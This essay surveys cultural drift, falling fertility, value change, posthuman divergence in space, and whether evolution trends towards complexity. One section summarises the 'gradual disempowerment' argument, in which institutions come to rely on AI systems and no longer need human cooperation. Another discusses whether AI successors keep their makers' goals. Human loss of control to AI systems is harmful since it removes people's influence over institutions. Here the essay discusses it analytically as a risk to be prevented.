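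Hanson's worry about cultural evolution is limited to norms that only a large group can change. A firm can test a new production method by itself, and it soon gains or loses business as a result. But a couple who want six children live among schools, houses and careers designed for people with one or two. Basic values are especially hard to vary because cultures punish those who depart from them. Hanson adds that modern societies admire activists who change morals, so values change quickly, with little selection for the changes that work.

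The result is cultural drift, a change in norms that selection is too weak to correct. Hanson's earlier post *Our Big Oops* distinguishes random change from a predictable return to inclinations that culture once restrained. He suspects that rich societies are reverting to forager habits, with more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility.

Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates, since healthy species do not usually decline amid plenty and peace. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he lists possible causes, including contraception, long education, pensions and the loss of nearby relatives. In each case, a habit that once led to children no longer does. Weak selection then slows the correction. Hanson suggests that a mistake that once took 50 years to correct now takes about 275. But he got this ratio of 5.5 by asking five chatbots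 for estimates and taking the middle one, so it deserves very little confidence.

### Who would inherit the world

Hanson expects world population to start falling in about thirty years and innovation then to nearly stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and Haredi (strictly observant) Jews would eventually replace the present civilisation. These groups double in number about every twenty years. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would become eight billion in under three centuries. Democracy, pacifism, gender equality and open inquiry might disappear unless these groups adopted them.

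The forecast assumes that the groups' birth rates will hold and that their children will keep staying in the group. If a generation lasts twenty-five years, a group that doubles every twenty years grows about 2.4-fold per generation. It would stop growing if about 58 per cent of the children who now stay were to leave. That would be a large change, but the groups might have to change a great deal to run the world themselves, because they now live as small minorities inside a rich society that defends them and does much of their research.

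Hanson compares them with the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. There is little direct evidence for these numbers. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark got a similar growth rate by assuming there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and calculating how fast they had to grow to reach later totals. Christians also gained many members by conversion, which the Amish rarely seek.

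*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed an interview with Hanson, accepts much of his diagnosis but doubts that innovation will collapse. Hanson relies on models in which people produce ideas, so a smaller population produces fewer. In a simple version, research effort is proportional to population. If population shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, all future research adds up to 1/0.01, or 100 years' work at the present level. Progress therefore has a limit, but it slows gradually, and after a century research would continue at about 37 per cent of the present rate. The essay also quotes Boyd and Richerson, who say that universities and other specialised institutions make innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap AI of human ability could keep innovation going, but doubts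 that it will arrive in time.

Birth rates may also have fallen for reasons largely unrelated to drifting values. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the decline to modern conditions, which make it cheap to remain childless and more expensive to have a third child. Under those conditions, people would have fewer children even if their values had not changed. Hanson could reply that a healthy culture would have adjusted its norms to the new costs, so the two explanations are compatible. But if costs are the main cause, the decline is not good evidence that other modern values are maladaptive.

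Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that there is too much selection, whereas Hanson thinks there is too little. In Tan's view, competition rewards success at proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what people really want. For example, a researcher might pursue citations at the expense of knowledge. Tan argues that this competition makes popular culture, universities and cities increasingly alike. Both could be right, because songs and scientific papers compete intensely while whole cultures hardly ever fail.

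A reader of Hanson's blog raised the more basic objection that if fertile groups outgrow the rest, cultural selection is working and Hanson should welcome it. Hanson in effect answers that he wants to save parts of the present culture, and that only adaptive cultures last. *Four Culture Fixes* therefore proposes, among other things, that profit-seeking firms run more of life, and that groups reward leaders according to market estimates of the group's future adaptive success. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, Hanson (2026) notes that the psychologist B. F. Skinner called for the deliberate design of cultures in 1971, but complains that neither Skinner nor later writers explained how to stop leaders from serving themselves. Rewarding leaders according to these estimates might solve that problem, but it would protect open inquiry only if open inquiry helped a group to multiply.

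### Whether national values are converging

Hanson's argument depends on a loss of variety, which surveys can partly check. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart overall. The gap widened most over tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. However, the values of neighbouring countries became more alike.

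Countries' values can move in the same direction and still diverge. If acceptance of divorce rose from 50 to 80 per cent in one country and from 30 to 40 in another, both would have become more accepting, but the gap between them would have doubled. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker found in 2000 that economic development tends to shift values towards tolerance and self-expression, but that a country's religious and political history also has a lasting effect. Institutions can narrow the differences. Plamen Akaliyski (2019) found that the longer a country had belonged to the European Union, the closer its values were to those of the founding members.

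Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find pressures towards both uniformity and diversity over a much longer period. Their theory predicts that societies become more alike as they adapt to a common environment, but that those descended from more diverse prehistoric populations remain more diverse. They report support for this in folklore, music and survey answers. They compare societies and do not track national values from year to year.

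These findings are evidence against a single world culture, at least in the values people report to interviewers. But fertility has fallen in countries as different as Iran, South Korea and Chile. Fernández-Villaverde reports that the recent decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, so it does not depend on Western wealth or Western attitudes to self-expression. Cultures may therefore remain varied in most of their values while becoming more alike in how they value having children, which most directly affects population size.

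### A method for studying future values

John Danaher thinks writers about the future too often imagine enormous technical change while assuming that values will stay the same. He proposes "axiological futurism", the systematic study of the values that human and posthuman civilisations might have and how those values might change. An axiology is an account of what is good or bad. In his scheme, it specifies which things are good, whose interests count, how these rank against each other, and how people should respond to them, such as by promoting or protecting them.

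A culture's system of values can change when people add or remove a good, widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count, or change how they rank these. Danaher counts the decline of religious objections to premarital sex as a change in the list of goods and bads. Giving women the vote either widened the circle or raised women's rank within it. Both ideas and material conditions, such as new technology, can drive these changes, and each usually affects the other.

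Danaher suggests mapping how a value could vary, then using history, comparisons between cultures, experiments and computer models to look for causes. He wants groups from several disciplines to do this, because a single author tends to follow one technology to one conclusion. He admits that nobody can predict future values precisely, and compares the work to scenario planning.

Danaher's own scenario replaces Morris's sources of energy with forms of intelligence. Societies can rely on individuals, groups or machines to solve problems, and he thinks each form of intelligence encourages values that protect it. A society that relies on individuals, for instance, will tend to treat the intelligent person as the most important object of moral concern. Danaher places real societies inside a triangle with the three pure types at its corners. The scheme helps people notice possibilities they might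 have missed, but he offers it as informed speculation. It has the same weakness as Morris's theory, because societies that rely on the same form of intelligence may still want very different things.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, examines what would happen to human values if institutions came to rely mainly on machines. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. Firms need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems gradually replaced humans in these roles, institutions would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content.

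This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending the outcome. A company might replace its staff with AI to survive against a rival that had already done so. A state that taxed automated firms would depend less on its citizens' consent. Changes in one institution could also weaken the others, for example if automated firms used their wealth to influence law and public opinion. People who tried to resist through politics might then find they had lost influence there too.

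States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many are autocratic, and a common explanation is that rulers who do not need to tax their people can more easily ignore them. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. These cases suggest that a government has less reason to heed its people when its income does not depend on their work, and that established democratic institutions can partly make up for this.

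The main reply draws on Carlsmith's distinction between labour and the values that direct it. People could stop working and still own the firms, elect the governments and instruct the machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these formal powers would last once nobody needed human cooperation, because laws and property rights depend on institutions that competition would keep changing. The strength of the reply depends on whether people could use advice from reliable AI systems to notice their loss of influence early and agree to prevent it.

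The argument also changes what we can expect group selection to preserve. When the Nuer expanded, their customs spread because those customs brought many people together to fight, and industrial states gained from healthy, literate populations. Competition between groups therefore favoured at least some norms that kept people alive and willing to cooperate. A group whose machines did its fighting, farming and research could outcompete its neighbours without such norms or many people.

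## How posthuman minds could diverge from one another

Cultures have changed people's values many times, but always in people with much the same bodies and brains. People everywhere tell stories, make jokes, play music, gossip and mourn their dead. If people could redesign their bodies and brains, they might no longer have this much in common. Their descendants could then diverge even without competition.

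### Removing shared limits

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the computer scientist Kaj Sotala argues that human nature depends on constraints. Eyes are useful only where there is light, so fish that live in dark caves eventually lose them. Human habits likewise suit creatures that have separate minds and cannot rewrite their own desires. Sotala pictures humanity in a small region of a much larger space of possible minds. If technology removes a constraint, minds can spread in a new direction.

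Direct links between brains might let a group share thoughts and memories until it no longer contained distinct persons. People might also learn to edit what they want. On a bad day, someone might make themselves slightly happier for good. Permanent bliss would then seem a little less strange, and the next adjustment would be easier to accept. Each step would be attractive in itself, so people could take it without rivals forcing them to.

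Sotala's main illustration does involve competition. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. By Sotala's account, the strands shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 over 74 generations, because shorter strands copied themselves faster and the lost genes were no longer useful. The experiment illustrates well how a trait can disappear once nothing requires it, but it is a poor model of divergence, since selection for speed pushed the strands towards a single stripped-down form. People who chose freely might change in many different ways, though they might also become more alike if most of them chose bliss.

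A commenter on the essay objected that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. For instance, relief from hunger has given people more time for art. But it did not let them remove their desire for art, as brain editing might.

### Where a series of wishes could lead

The same thing could happen even if a powerful AI granted people's wishes faithfully and never deceived them. Someone might ask to feel less envy, want different things as a result, and then ask for those. The AI would grant the new wishes too, although its own help had produced them. Everyone might approve of each change at the time and still end up with lives that nobody at the start would have endorsed.

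A simple model shows how far small changes in values could add up. In the model, a person's values are a point in a space with many dimensions, and each change moves the point one unit in a random direction. After *n* changes, the point is typically about √*n* units from where it began, or 10 units after 100 changes and 100 units after 10,000. Two people who began with the same values and changed independently would typically be about √(2*n*) units apart, or 141 units after 10,000 changes each. If everyone accepts values up to two units from their own, each change is acceptable when it happens, but the people at the start would reject the result of 100 changes.

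Suppose that before each change, something pulls the point back towards its starting position by a fraction *k* of the distance. The average squared distance then levels off at 1/(2*k* − *k*²). If *k* is 1 per cent, this is about 50, so the typical distance stays at about seven units however many changes follow. Inherited human nature may have acted as such a pull, because the children of even the strangest culture are born with ordinary appetites and fears. If people could edit those appetites and fears too, the pull would disappear.

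Real changes in values are not random. A person who stops despising foreigners after meeting some may be applying an old belief in fairness more accurately. If most changes correct mistakes, values might settle once people had found them. A sufficiently intelligent AI would also foresee where a series of wishes was leading and could warn people. But it would need a way to tell an improvement from a mere change, and if it refused a wish, it would be imposing earlier values on people who no longer held them.

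Value drift might also end in lock-in, where some values last for a very long time because people have made change almost impossible. If each change has even a small fixed chance of producing values whose holders prevent further change, lock-in will eventually happen. Groups whose values were locked in at different points would then stay different.

### Isolation in space

New species often form when a barrier such as a sea divides a population. Each part accumulates its own mutations and adapts to its own conditions, until the two can no longer interbreed. A little contact between them can prevent much of this divergence. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that about one migrant per generation is enough to keep two populations from drifting far apart by chance.

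The philosopher Émile P. Torres (then publishing as Phil Torres) applies this idea to space settlement in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), an essay in *Nautilus*. Different planets and space stations would favour different traits, as different islands do. Torres expects natural selection to matter less than the settlers' own changes to their bodies and brains, which could give them new emotions and ways of thinking. Their languages, religions and governments would also diverge.

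Settlers could stay in touch, but with delays, because no signal travels faster than light. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience each delay as a thousand times longer.

| Signal path | One-way delay | Delay as experienced at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | About a minute |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
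| Sun to Neptune | About 4 hours | Nearly 6 months |
| Earth to the star Epsilon Eridani | 10.5 years | 10,500 years |
| Across the Milky Way | About 100,000 years | 100 million years |
| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 2.5 billion years |

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018) complains that Torres treats all these scales alike. He considers the delays inside the Solar System trivial, and compares delays of years or decades with those of ancient empires. That comparison fits only the shorter delays. A letter from Spain to the Philippines could take more than a year in the sixteenth century, but no empire has had to wait decades for a reply. Still, he is right that a colony on Mars is a much weaker cause of divergence than settlement across a galaxy, at least for minds that run at human speed.

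Settlers around other stars could stay in contact with Earth despite long delays. At Epsilon Eridani, they could receive all of Earth's songs, laws and arguments ten and a half years late, and uploads could travel there as signals. Animals on an island have no such link with the mainland. The settlers would still grow apart from Earth if they changed a lot in the time messages took to arrive, or if they lost interest in the messages.

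### Exact copies and trade

Digital minds also have ways of staying the same that animals lack. Error-correcting codes can repair accidental changes. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the research organisation Forethought describes how a society could check for deliberate changes by reloading an original AI to test whether later versions have kept its goals. Forethought compares this to a United States in which judges could consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Digital minds also need not die, so new generations would no longer replace those who hold old values.

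Each settlement could carry its own copy of the original, so the check would work without any signal from home. But the settlers would have to keep accepting the copy's verdicts even after they had become far more capable than the copy, which might not understand their questions.

Trade gives distant groups a reason to keep a common language and honour the same agreements. It also rewards difference, because people gain most from partners who have what they lack. Sending goods between stars would be extremely expensive, so most of this trade would probably be in information. Trade could help very different minds understand each other without making them alike.

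### Merged minds

Some minds might stop being separate. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose connecting two people's brains so that they work as one. They start from the opposite operation, in which surgeons cut the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connect the two halves of a human brain. This can produce two streams of attention, each with its own knowledge and preferences. They think joining two brains would need at least millions of connections, whereas an implant that let a person control a robotic hand by thought had 96 electrodes. Their preferred method is an "exocortex", an artificial extension that the brain would learn to use like its own tissue and that could link to other people's.

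An economist who merged minds with a physicist might notice connections between the two subjects that neither would have thought to ask about. Sotala and Valpola also compare a merger to an alliance that pursues both sides' goals and in which neither side can betray the other. A mind that wanted to promote Finland's economic interests could easily merge with one that wanted the same for Sweden, but it would hesitate more to merge with one that wanted the same for Uganda. Mergers would therefore be most common among minds that were already similar, and the widest differences might remain.

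Distrust would be another obstacle, since an enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to join a group. Some people would also refuse to give up their identity. Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds willing to do so could have an advantage, much as bacteria benefit from taking up each other's genes. Eventually minds might share almost all their knowledge and memories and differ only in their goals. Such a world would have few distinct personalities, but its inhabitants might still disagree completely about what to do.

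Millidge thinks AI systems could combine into "super-minds", as single cells once combined to form animals. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because generals rebelled and officials kept the taxes. Instead of relying on such subordinates, an AI could send out copies of itself and share their thoughts directly. He expects a super-mind to have fairly broad values as long as joining is voluntary, because minds that do not care about paperclips would not join one that cared about nothing else. He also suggests that minds might combine temporarily, as slime mould cells do, or that one part of a super-mind might copy itself at the expense of the rest, like a cancer.

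Super-minds would think more slowly as they grew. A signal crosses the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so a mind of that size could think at roughly human speed. A shell of machinery round the Sun at the Earth's distance would be nearly 17 light minutes across, and any thought that involved all of it would take at least that long. A mind with a part at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would need years for such a thought. Its distant parts would have to think independently, which would make them more like successors than parts of the same mind.

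Millidge concludes that the size of a realm with one set of values depends on how reliably a mind can align its successors, or give them its own goals. Suppose that settlers advance ten light years at a time and that each new settlement keeps its founder's values with probability *r*. After *n* steps, a fraction *r*ⁿ of frontier settlements would still have the original values. If *r* is 99 per cent, half would have lost them after 69 steps, or 690 light years. For half to keep them across the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way, only about one new settlement in 14,400 could lose its founder's values. Longer journeys would help, because there would be fewer successors to align.

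Millidge thinks a mind would have no reason to send a probe that was going to diverge, since some other mind might as well settle the territory. This claim is too strong, because even imperfect successors can spread some of their maker's values, and the alternative might be an empty galaxy or a hostile neighbour.

### Whether divergent species would fight

Torres argues that neighbouring species with very different minds would often be hostile to one another, because they could not judge each other's intentions and each might doubt that the others could feel pain. A species that armed itself out of caution would alarm its neighbours, who would arm in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when nobody wants one.

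States reduce this danger among their own citizens by policing everyone, a solution Torres takes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who called the state a Leviathan. A galactic state could not respond in time. The planet Gliese 581 d is 20.4 light years away, so news of an attack there would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and ships sent at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years to arrive. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work. With perhaps billions of species in existence, a victim might not know who had attacked it, or might not survive to retaliate. Striking first could then seem prudent. Torres concludes that settling space might make human extinction more likely, and says of colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better", a passage that *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes from the original journal article.

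Having more neighbours makes an attack by at least one of them more likely. If each of a thousand neighbours had a one in a thousand chance of attacking in a given century, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 per cent. But having many neighbours also makes it less sensible to strike first, because a species that destroyed one would still have 999 others, all with a new reason to fear it.

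Cirkovic expects posthumans to be more peaceful than humans, because aggression and the defence of territory come from natural selection, which he thinks they will leave behind. This is his weakest reply, because fear alone can create a security dilemma, and minds that copy themselves may still be subject to selection. He himself argues that an AI that valued only spaceships would defeat one that valued only paperclips and spread its own values through the universe, which would be selection through expansion and conflict.

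His points about distance are stronger. An interstellar army would require enormous resources, defenders might have a large advantage, and nobody would need to plunder an inhabited system while billions of stars were unclaimed. Fanatics could spread their beliefs by radio with fewer resources. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns would release. However, Torres's argument does not depend on such a weapon, since a redirected asteroid could devastate a planet.

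Cirkovic also points out that posthumans would diverge on Earth, where their enemies would be much closer. If diversity leads to war, people would have even more reason to suppress it there than in space. He considers such suppression worse than diversity itself, and blames religious wars, genocides and Stalin's purges on attempts to impose uniformity. These cases do not show which is worse, because each involved both diversity and an attempt to suppress it.

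Many settlements would also provide insurance, since a disaster that destroyed one might spare the others. Let *q* be the chance that a local disaster destroys any one settlement in some period, and *c* the chance of a disaster that destroys them all. With *n* settlements, the chance of losing everything is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed independently (*q*), and there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys them all (*c*). A single settlement then has a 10.9 per cent chance of destruction. With five, the chance of losing them all is just over 1 per cent, and adding more would hardly reduce it. Torres in effect claims that *c* would rise as settlements multiplied and became hostile, while Cirkovic thinks distance would keep it low, but neither has a way to measure it.

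Divergence could protect values as well as lives. If each of twenty independent lineages had only a 10 per cent chance of keeping music, the chance that at least one kept it would be about 88 per cent. But the lineages would have to separate before they gave music up, and people may learn to edit their desires long before they can reach another star.

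## Whether evolution tends towards greater complexity

Lineages that change at random diverge in no overall direction. Many people nevertheless see a direction in the history of life, from bacteria through fish and apes to humans, and expect minds more complex than ours to come next. That forecast depends on whether complexity has tended to increase and, if so, why.

### What to measure

In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, the palaeontologist Daniel McShea (1996) objects that the sequence from bacteria to humans follows only one path through a very large tree, and that biologists do not agree on what complexity is. He defines it as the number of different types of parts a thing has, or of different interactions between them. He deliberately ignores whether the parts do anything useful, so a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. If the definition included usefulness, nobody could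 test whether complexity is useful.

Nesting, the number of levels of parts within wholes, is a separate measure of complexity. The complex cells of animals and plants arose when simpler cells combined, an animal's body contains many of these complex cells, and an ant colony contains many ants. Animals can evolve new types of parts without adding a level, for instance if some of their identical legs evolve into claws.

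McShea doubts that "more complex overall" means anything. A trilobite might have fewer types of parts than a human but more interactions between them, just as a balloon can have more volume than a cannonball but less mass.

Genome size is a poor guide to an organism's complexity. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, while that of a small fern from New Caledonia has about 160 billion. Gene count is not much better, since humans and a millimetre-long roundworm each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. McShea finds this unsurprising, because the complexity of instructions need not match that of the result, just as mayonnaise has a complicated recipe but is uniform throughout.

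Functional information, a more recent measure, depends on how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a particular job well.

### A walk that starts at a wall

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, argued in *Full House* (1996) that average complexity would have risen even if evolution did not favour it. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could become more complex but not simpler. He called this lower limit a "left wall".

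Suppose a lineage starts with a complexity of 0, the minimum. At each step it moves up or down by one with equal chance, except that a downward step at the minimum leaves it where it is. These are its chances of being at each level:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | – | – | – | 0 |
| **After 1 step** | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – | 0.5 |
| **After 2 steps** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | – | 0.75 |
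| **After 3 steps** | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.0 |

The average rises because the wall cancels some of the downward steps. It reaches about 7.5 after 100 steps and about 79 after 10,000, and it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If many lineages take such walks, the highest complexity that any of them has reached also keeps rising. Yet no level ever becomes more common than the minimum. Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, similarly claims that the "modal complexity of life has never changed", meaning that the most common kind of organism is still about as simple as a bacterium. He adds that all life was single-celled for five-sixths of its history.

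The “drunkard's walk” model in *Full House* allows natural selection to cause individual changes in complexity. Peter Corning's review of the book, *The “Drunkard's Walk” Theory of Complexity*, disputes the idea that organisms merely wander into complexity without natural selection, but the model does not depend on that idea. Selection might build an eye in one lineage and remove it in another that has moved into a cave, and the two changes would cancel out in the average. Gregory (2008), in *Evolutionary Trends*, compares such lineages to particles diffusing through a fluid, which each move for physical reasons but have no common direction.

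In *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accuses Gould of misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in a drive towards complexity. McShea's survey of the literature partly supports both men. It lists many evolutionists, from Lamarck to the 1990s, who thought complexity generally increased, but also sceptics such as George Williams, who wrote thirty years before Gould's *Full House*. The correctness of Gould's explanation doesn't depend on whether he was fair to his colleagues.

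### Passive and driven trends

The walk shows that an unbiased process could have produced the trend, but not that it did. A trend is passive if lineages spread away from a lower limit without bias, as in Gould's explanation, and driven if the lineages themselves tend to become more complex. In a driven version of the example, where each step has a 60 per cent chance of going up, average complexity would be about 22 after 100 steps and about 2,000 after 10,000.

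McShea developed three tests to tell passive trends from driven ones. The simplest is to look at the least complex members of a group. If they become more complex along with the rest, the trend is probably driven. But a stable minimum fits either kind of trend, since a weak bias towards complexity may still leave some lineages at the minimum. The survival of bacteria therefore does not show that the trend was passive. Gregory adds that the minimum can also rise because the simplest groups happen to die out, even if no surviving lineage tends to become more complex.

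Comparing ancestors with their descendants is more informative. Lineages well above the minimum complexity should become simpler as often as they become more complex if the trend is passive, whereas increases should outnumber decreases if it is driven. Ancestors near the minimum don't help distinguish the two, because they can hardly become simpler in either case. Paleontologists can rarely identify a species' actual ancestor, so they usually compare earlier and later members of the same group.

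The third test uses the shape of the distribution. Either kind of trend can produce a group in which most species are fairly simple and a long tail is much more complex. Within smaller groups of related species far from the wall, the distribution should be roughly symmetrical if the wall caused this skew, but skewed if a bias acts on every lineage. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) extended this method to estimate how much of a single trend is passive and how much is driven.

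A driven trend need not result from natural selection. It may arise because mutations produce some changes more readily than others. Selection can also cause a passive trend, if organisms below a certain complexity cannot survive but further complexity gives no general advantage.

Whether a trend is driven or passive affects forecasts. In a passage that Gregory quotes, McShea considers the supposed trend towards intelligence in primates. If the trend is driven, we can expect our descendants to become more intelligent. If it is passive, a species as far above the minimum as ours is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

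### What the tests have found

McShea applied the ancestor-descendant test to backbones, which suit it because their vertebrae are similar parts that can become more or less alike. Fish have fairly uniform vertebrae, while mammals' vertebrae differ greatly from neck to tail, so maximum complexity has clearly risen. Pobojewski reports in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* that McShea took six kinds of measurement from about thirty modern mammals, including squirrels, giraffes and whales, and compared them with measurements from their ancestors. Most comparisons showed no significant change, and the rest were as likely to show a decrease as an increase. McShea concluded that the trend was passive.

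A sample of thirty could easily miss a modest bias. If 60 per cent of changes were increases, we would expect 18 increases in thirty comparisons, but an unbiased process would produce at least that many about 18 per cent of the time.

The University of Lincoln's *New Research Shows the Spinal Column of Mammals Became More Elaborate* describes a much larger study, of 1,136 living species from shrews to blue whales. The researchers counted the vertebrae in each region of the spine and used a family tree to estimate those of extinct ancestors. Increases in complexity outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. However, skew within the smaller groups made up only about a quarter to a third of the total skew, so the researchers judged the trend mostly passive, with a driven component.

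These results need not conflict, because McShea measured the shapes of vertebrae and the later team counted the vertebrae. The later team sampled no fossil ancestors, and Gregory warns that estimates of ancestors from living species alone are least accurate when there is a trend. A third study, announced by the Field Museum (2019), found that the complexity of mammal spines increased in a few distinct steps, which it linked to an active way of life. If increases are that rare, most pairs of ancestors and descendants would show no change, as McShea found, even if the rare steps mostly went upwards.

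Crustaceans provide the best evidence for a driven trend. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much an animal's limbs differ from one another. A shrimp-like ancestor might have many similar pairs of legs, while a lobster has claws, walking legs and swimming legs. Complexity rose over time among 66 fossil groups. They also paired twelve ancient groups with living relatives, and the living ones were more complex in ten or eleven of the pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, ten or more increases would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

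In *From More to Fewer*, Adamowicz and Purvis (2006) tested an old claim that arthropods, the group that includes crustaceans, tend to lose repeated parts. They concluded that this loss may be an important trend but is not a law. An animal could therefore become simpler in its number of limbs while gaining complexity in the number of limb types.

Other groups show no consistent pattern. The number of limb types in free-living aquatic arthropods rose during roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, the curves where the shell's inner walls met its outer surface became more intricate, then slightly less so later in the group's history. Sponges became more likely to live as colonies, while corals became less likely to.

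McShea found good evidence that complexity increased across animals as a whole only in the number of cell types, and only early in their history. Even those counts may be unreliable, because biologists have studied human tissue far more closely than worm tissue. He therefore recommended "an emphatic agnosticism". The later studies of crustaceans and mammals make a driven trend more likely in those groups, but they do not establish whether there was one across life as a whole.

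### Organisms inside organisms

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry take a different approach in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Instead of measuring complexity across many species, they identify eight events that changed how organisms store and pass on information:

- Molecules that copied themselves came together inside compartments.
- Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
- DNA and proteins took over the work that RNA had done alone.
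- Complex cells with a nucleus arose from simpler ones.
- Sexual populations arose from asexual clones.
- Animals, plants and fungi arose from single-celled ancestors.
- Solitary animals formed colonies with members that do not reproduce.
- Human societies with language arose from those of other primates.

In several of these transitions, units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. A human liver cell, for instance, has no descendants outside the body it belongs to.

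McShea accepts that the transitions happened but objects that no single standard makes them all increases in complexity. Some add a level of nesting, but others, such as the origin of sex or language, do not obviously add one. He suspects that the list reflects how close each event brings us to human beings.

He later built a more consistent scale, which counts levels of nesting and divides each level according to how well the parts form a single individual. In *The Hierarchical Structure of Organisms* (2001), he compared this scale with the fossil record and found that the greatest depth of nesting in any organism increased from the first bacteria to the first tightly integrated animal colonies, roughly half a billion years ago. Of all the measures, nesting shows the clearest rise in the maximum.

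Whether the rise was driven is less clear. In another 2001 paper, McShea noted that several lineages had made major gains in nesting, while major losses were hard to find outside parasites and other organisms that live on or in a host. This suggests a bias towards gains, but he considered the question open because nobody had compared gains and losses systematically. Losses may be harder to notice, since a single-celled descendant of an animal might look much like any other single cell. One possible example is yeasts, which descend from fungi that grew as many-celled threads.

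In *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, Stewart (2019) accepts Gould's explanation of complexity in general, but argues that selection drove the trend towards larger cooperative groups. He thinks these groups have advantages, such as the division of labour, but free riders usually prevent them from forming. Stewart's solution is "management", by which he means any process that can reward members that cooperate and restrain those that do not. He thinks RNA may have managed the contents of early cells, much as governments manage citizens.

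This mechanism explains how a transition can happen, and it fits the conditions under which selfish agents cooperate. But it shows only that gains are possible, not that they outnumber losses. Stewart also acknowledges that immediate selection will not extend the trend further on Earth, so people would have to continue it deliberately. If so, we can infer little from the past trend about what will happen if nobody chooses to continue it.

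### Complexity without any benefit

Complexity might tend to increase even if it were useless. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon defend this idea in *Biology's First Law* (2010), where they call it the zero-force evolutionary law. According to the law, diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and inheritance, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. "Zero-force" means that the tendency exists without selection, just as an object in Newton's physics keeps moving when no force acts on it.

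Suppose an animal has two identical pairs of legs, and the length of each pair changes at random by one unit up or down in each period. After one period the pairs have an even chance of differing by two units, so the average difference is 1 unit. After two periods it is 1.5 units. The animal has become more complex by McShea's definition, although nothing favoured the difference.

This resembles Gould's wall, because identical parts cannot become more alike. But if the legs can also vary in thickness, colour, stiffness and many other traits, they have far more ways to become more different than to become more alike, even after they have begun to differ. The tendency can therefore continue well away from the wall. Mutant fruit flies in laboratories, which face weak selection, tend to have more differentiated parts than normal flies. This evidence offers only moderate support, because people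 may keep mutants because they look odd.

The law does not predict what will happen in any particular case. Selection usually keeps a pair of legs the same length, since an animal with uneven legs runs badly. McShea and Brandon would describe this as a force that opposes the tendency towards complexity. An increase in complexity therefore supports the law, but a decrease refutes it only if someone can show that selection and constraints were absent.

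Useless complexity can also become hard to remove. Gregory Finnigan and colleagues (2012) studied a ring of proteins in a molecular machine that helps cells control their acidity. Most organisms build the ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi use three. The researchers reconstructed the ancestral proteins and found that a gene had duplicated, after which each copy lost the ability to fill some positions in the ring. The cell then needed both copies to do what one had done before. This explanation doesn't require the extra protein to have ever made the machine work better.

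Such changes spread more easily in small populations, where chance can outweigh weak selection. Thomas LaBar and Christoph Adami (2016) found this in populations of self-copying computer programs. Both small and large populations evolved longer programs than medium-sized ones did. Small populations accumulated slightly harmful additions, while large ones had enough members for rare helpful additions to arise.

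### Parasites and other organisms that lose parts

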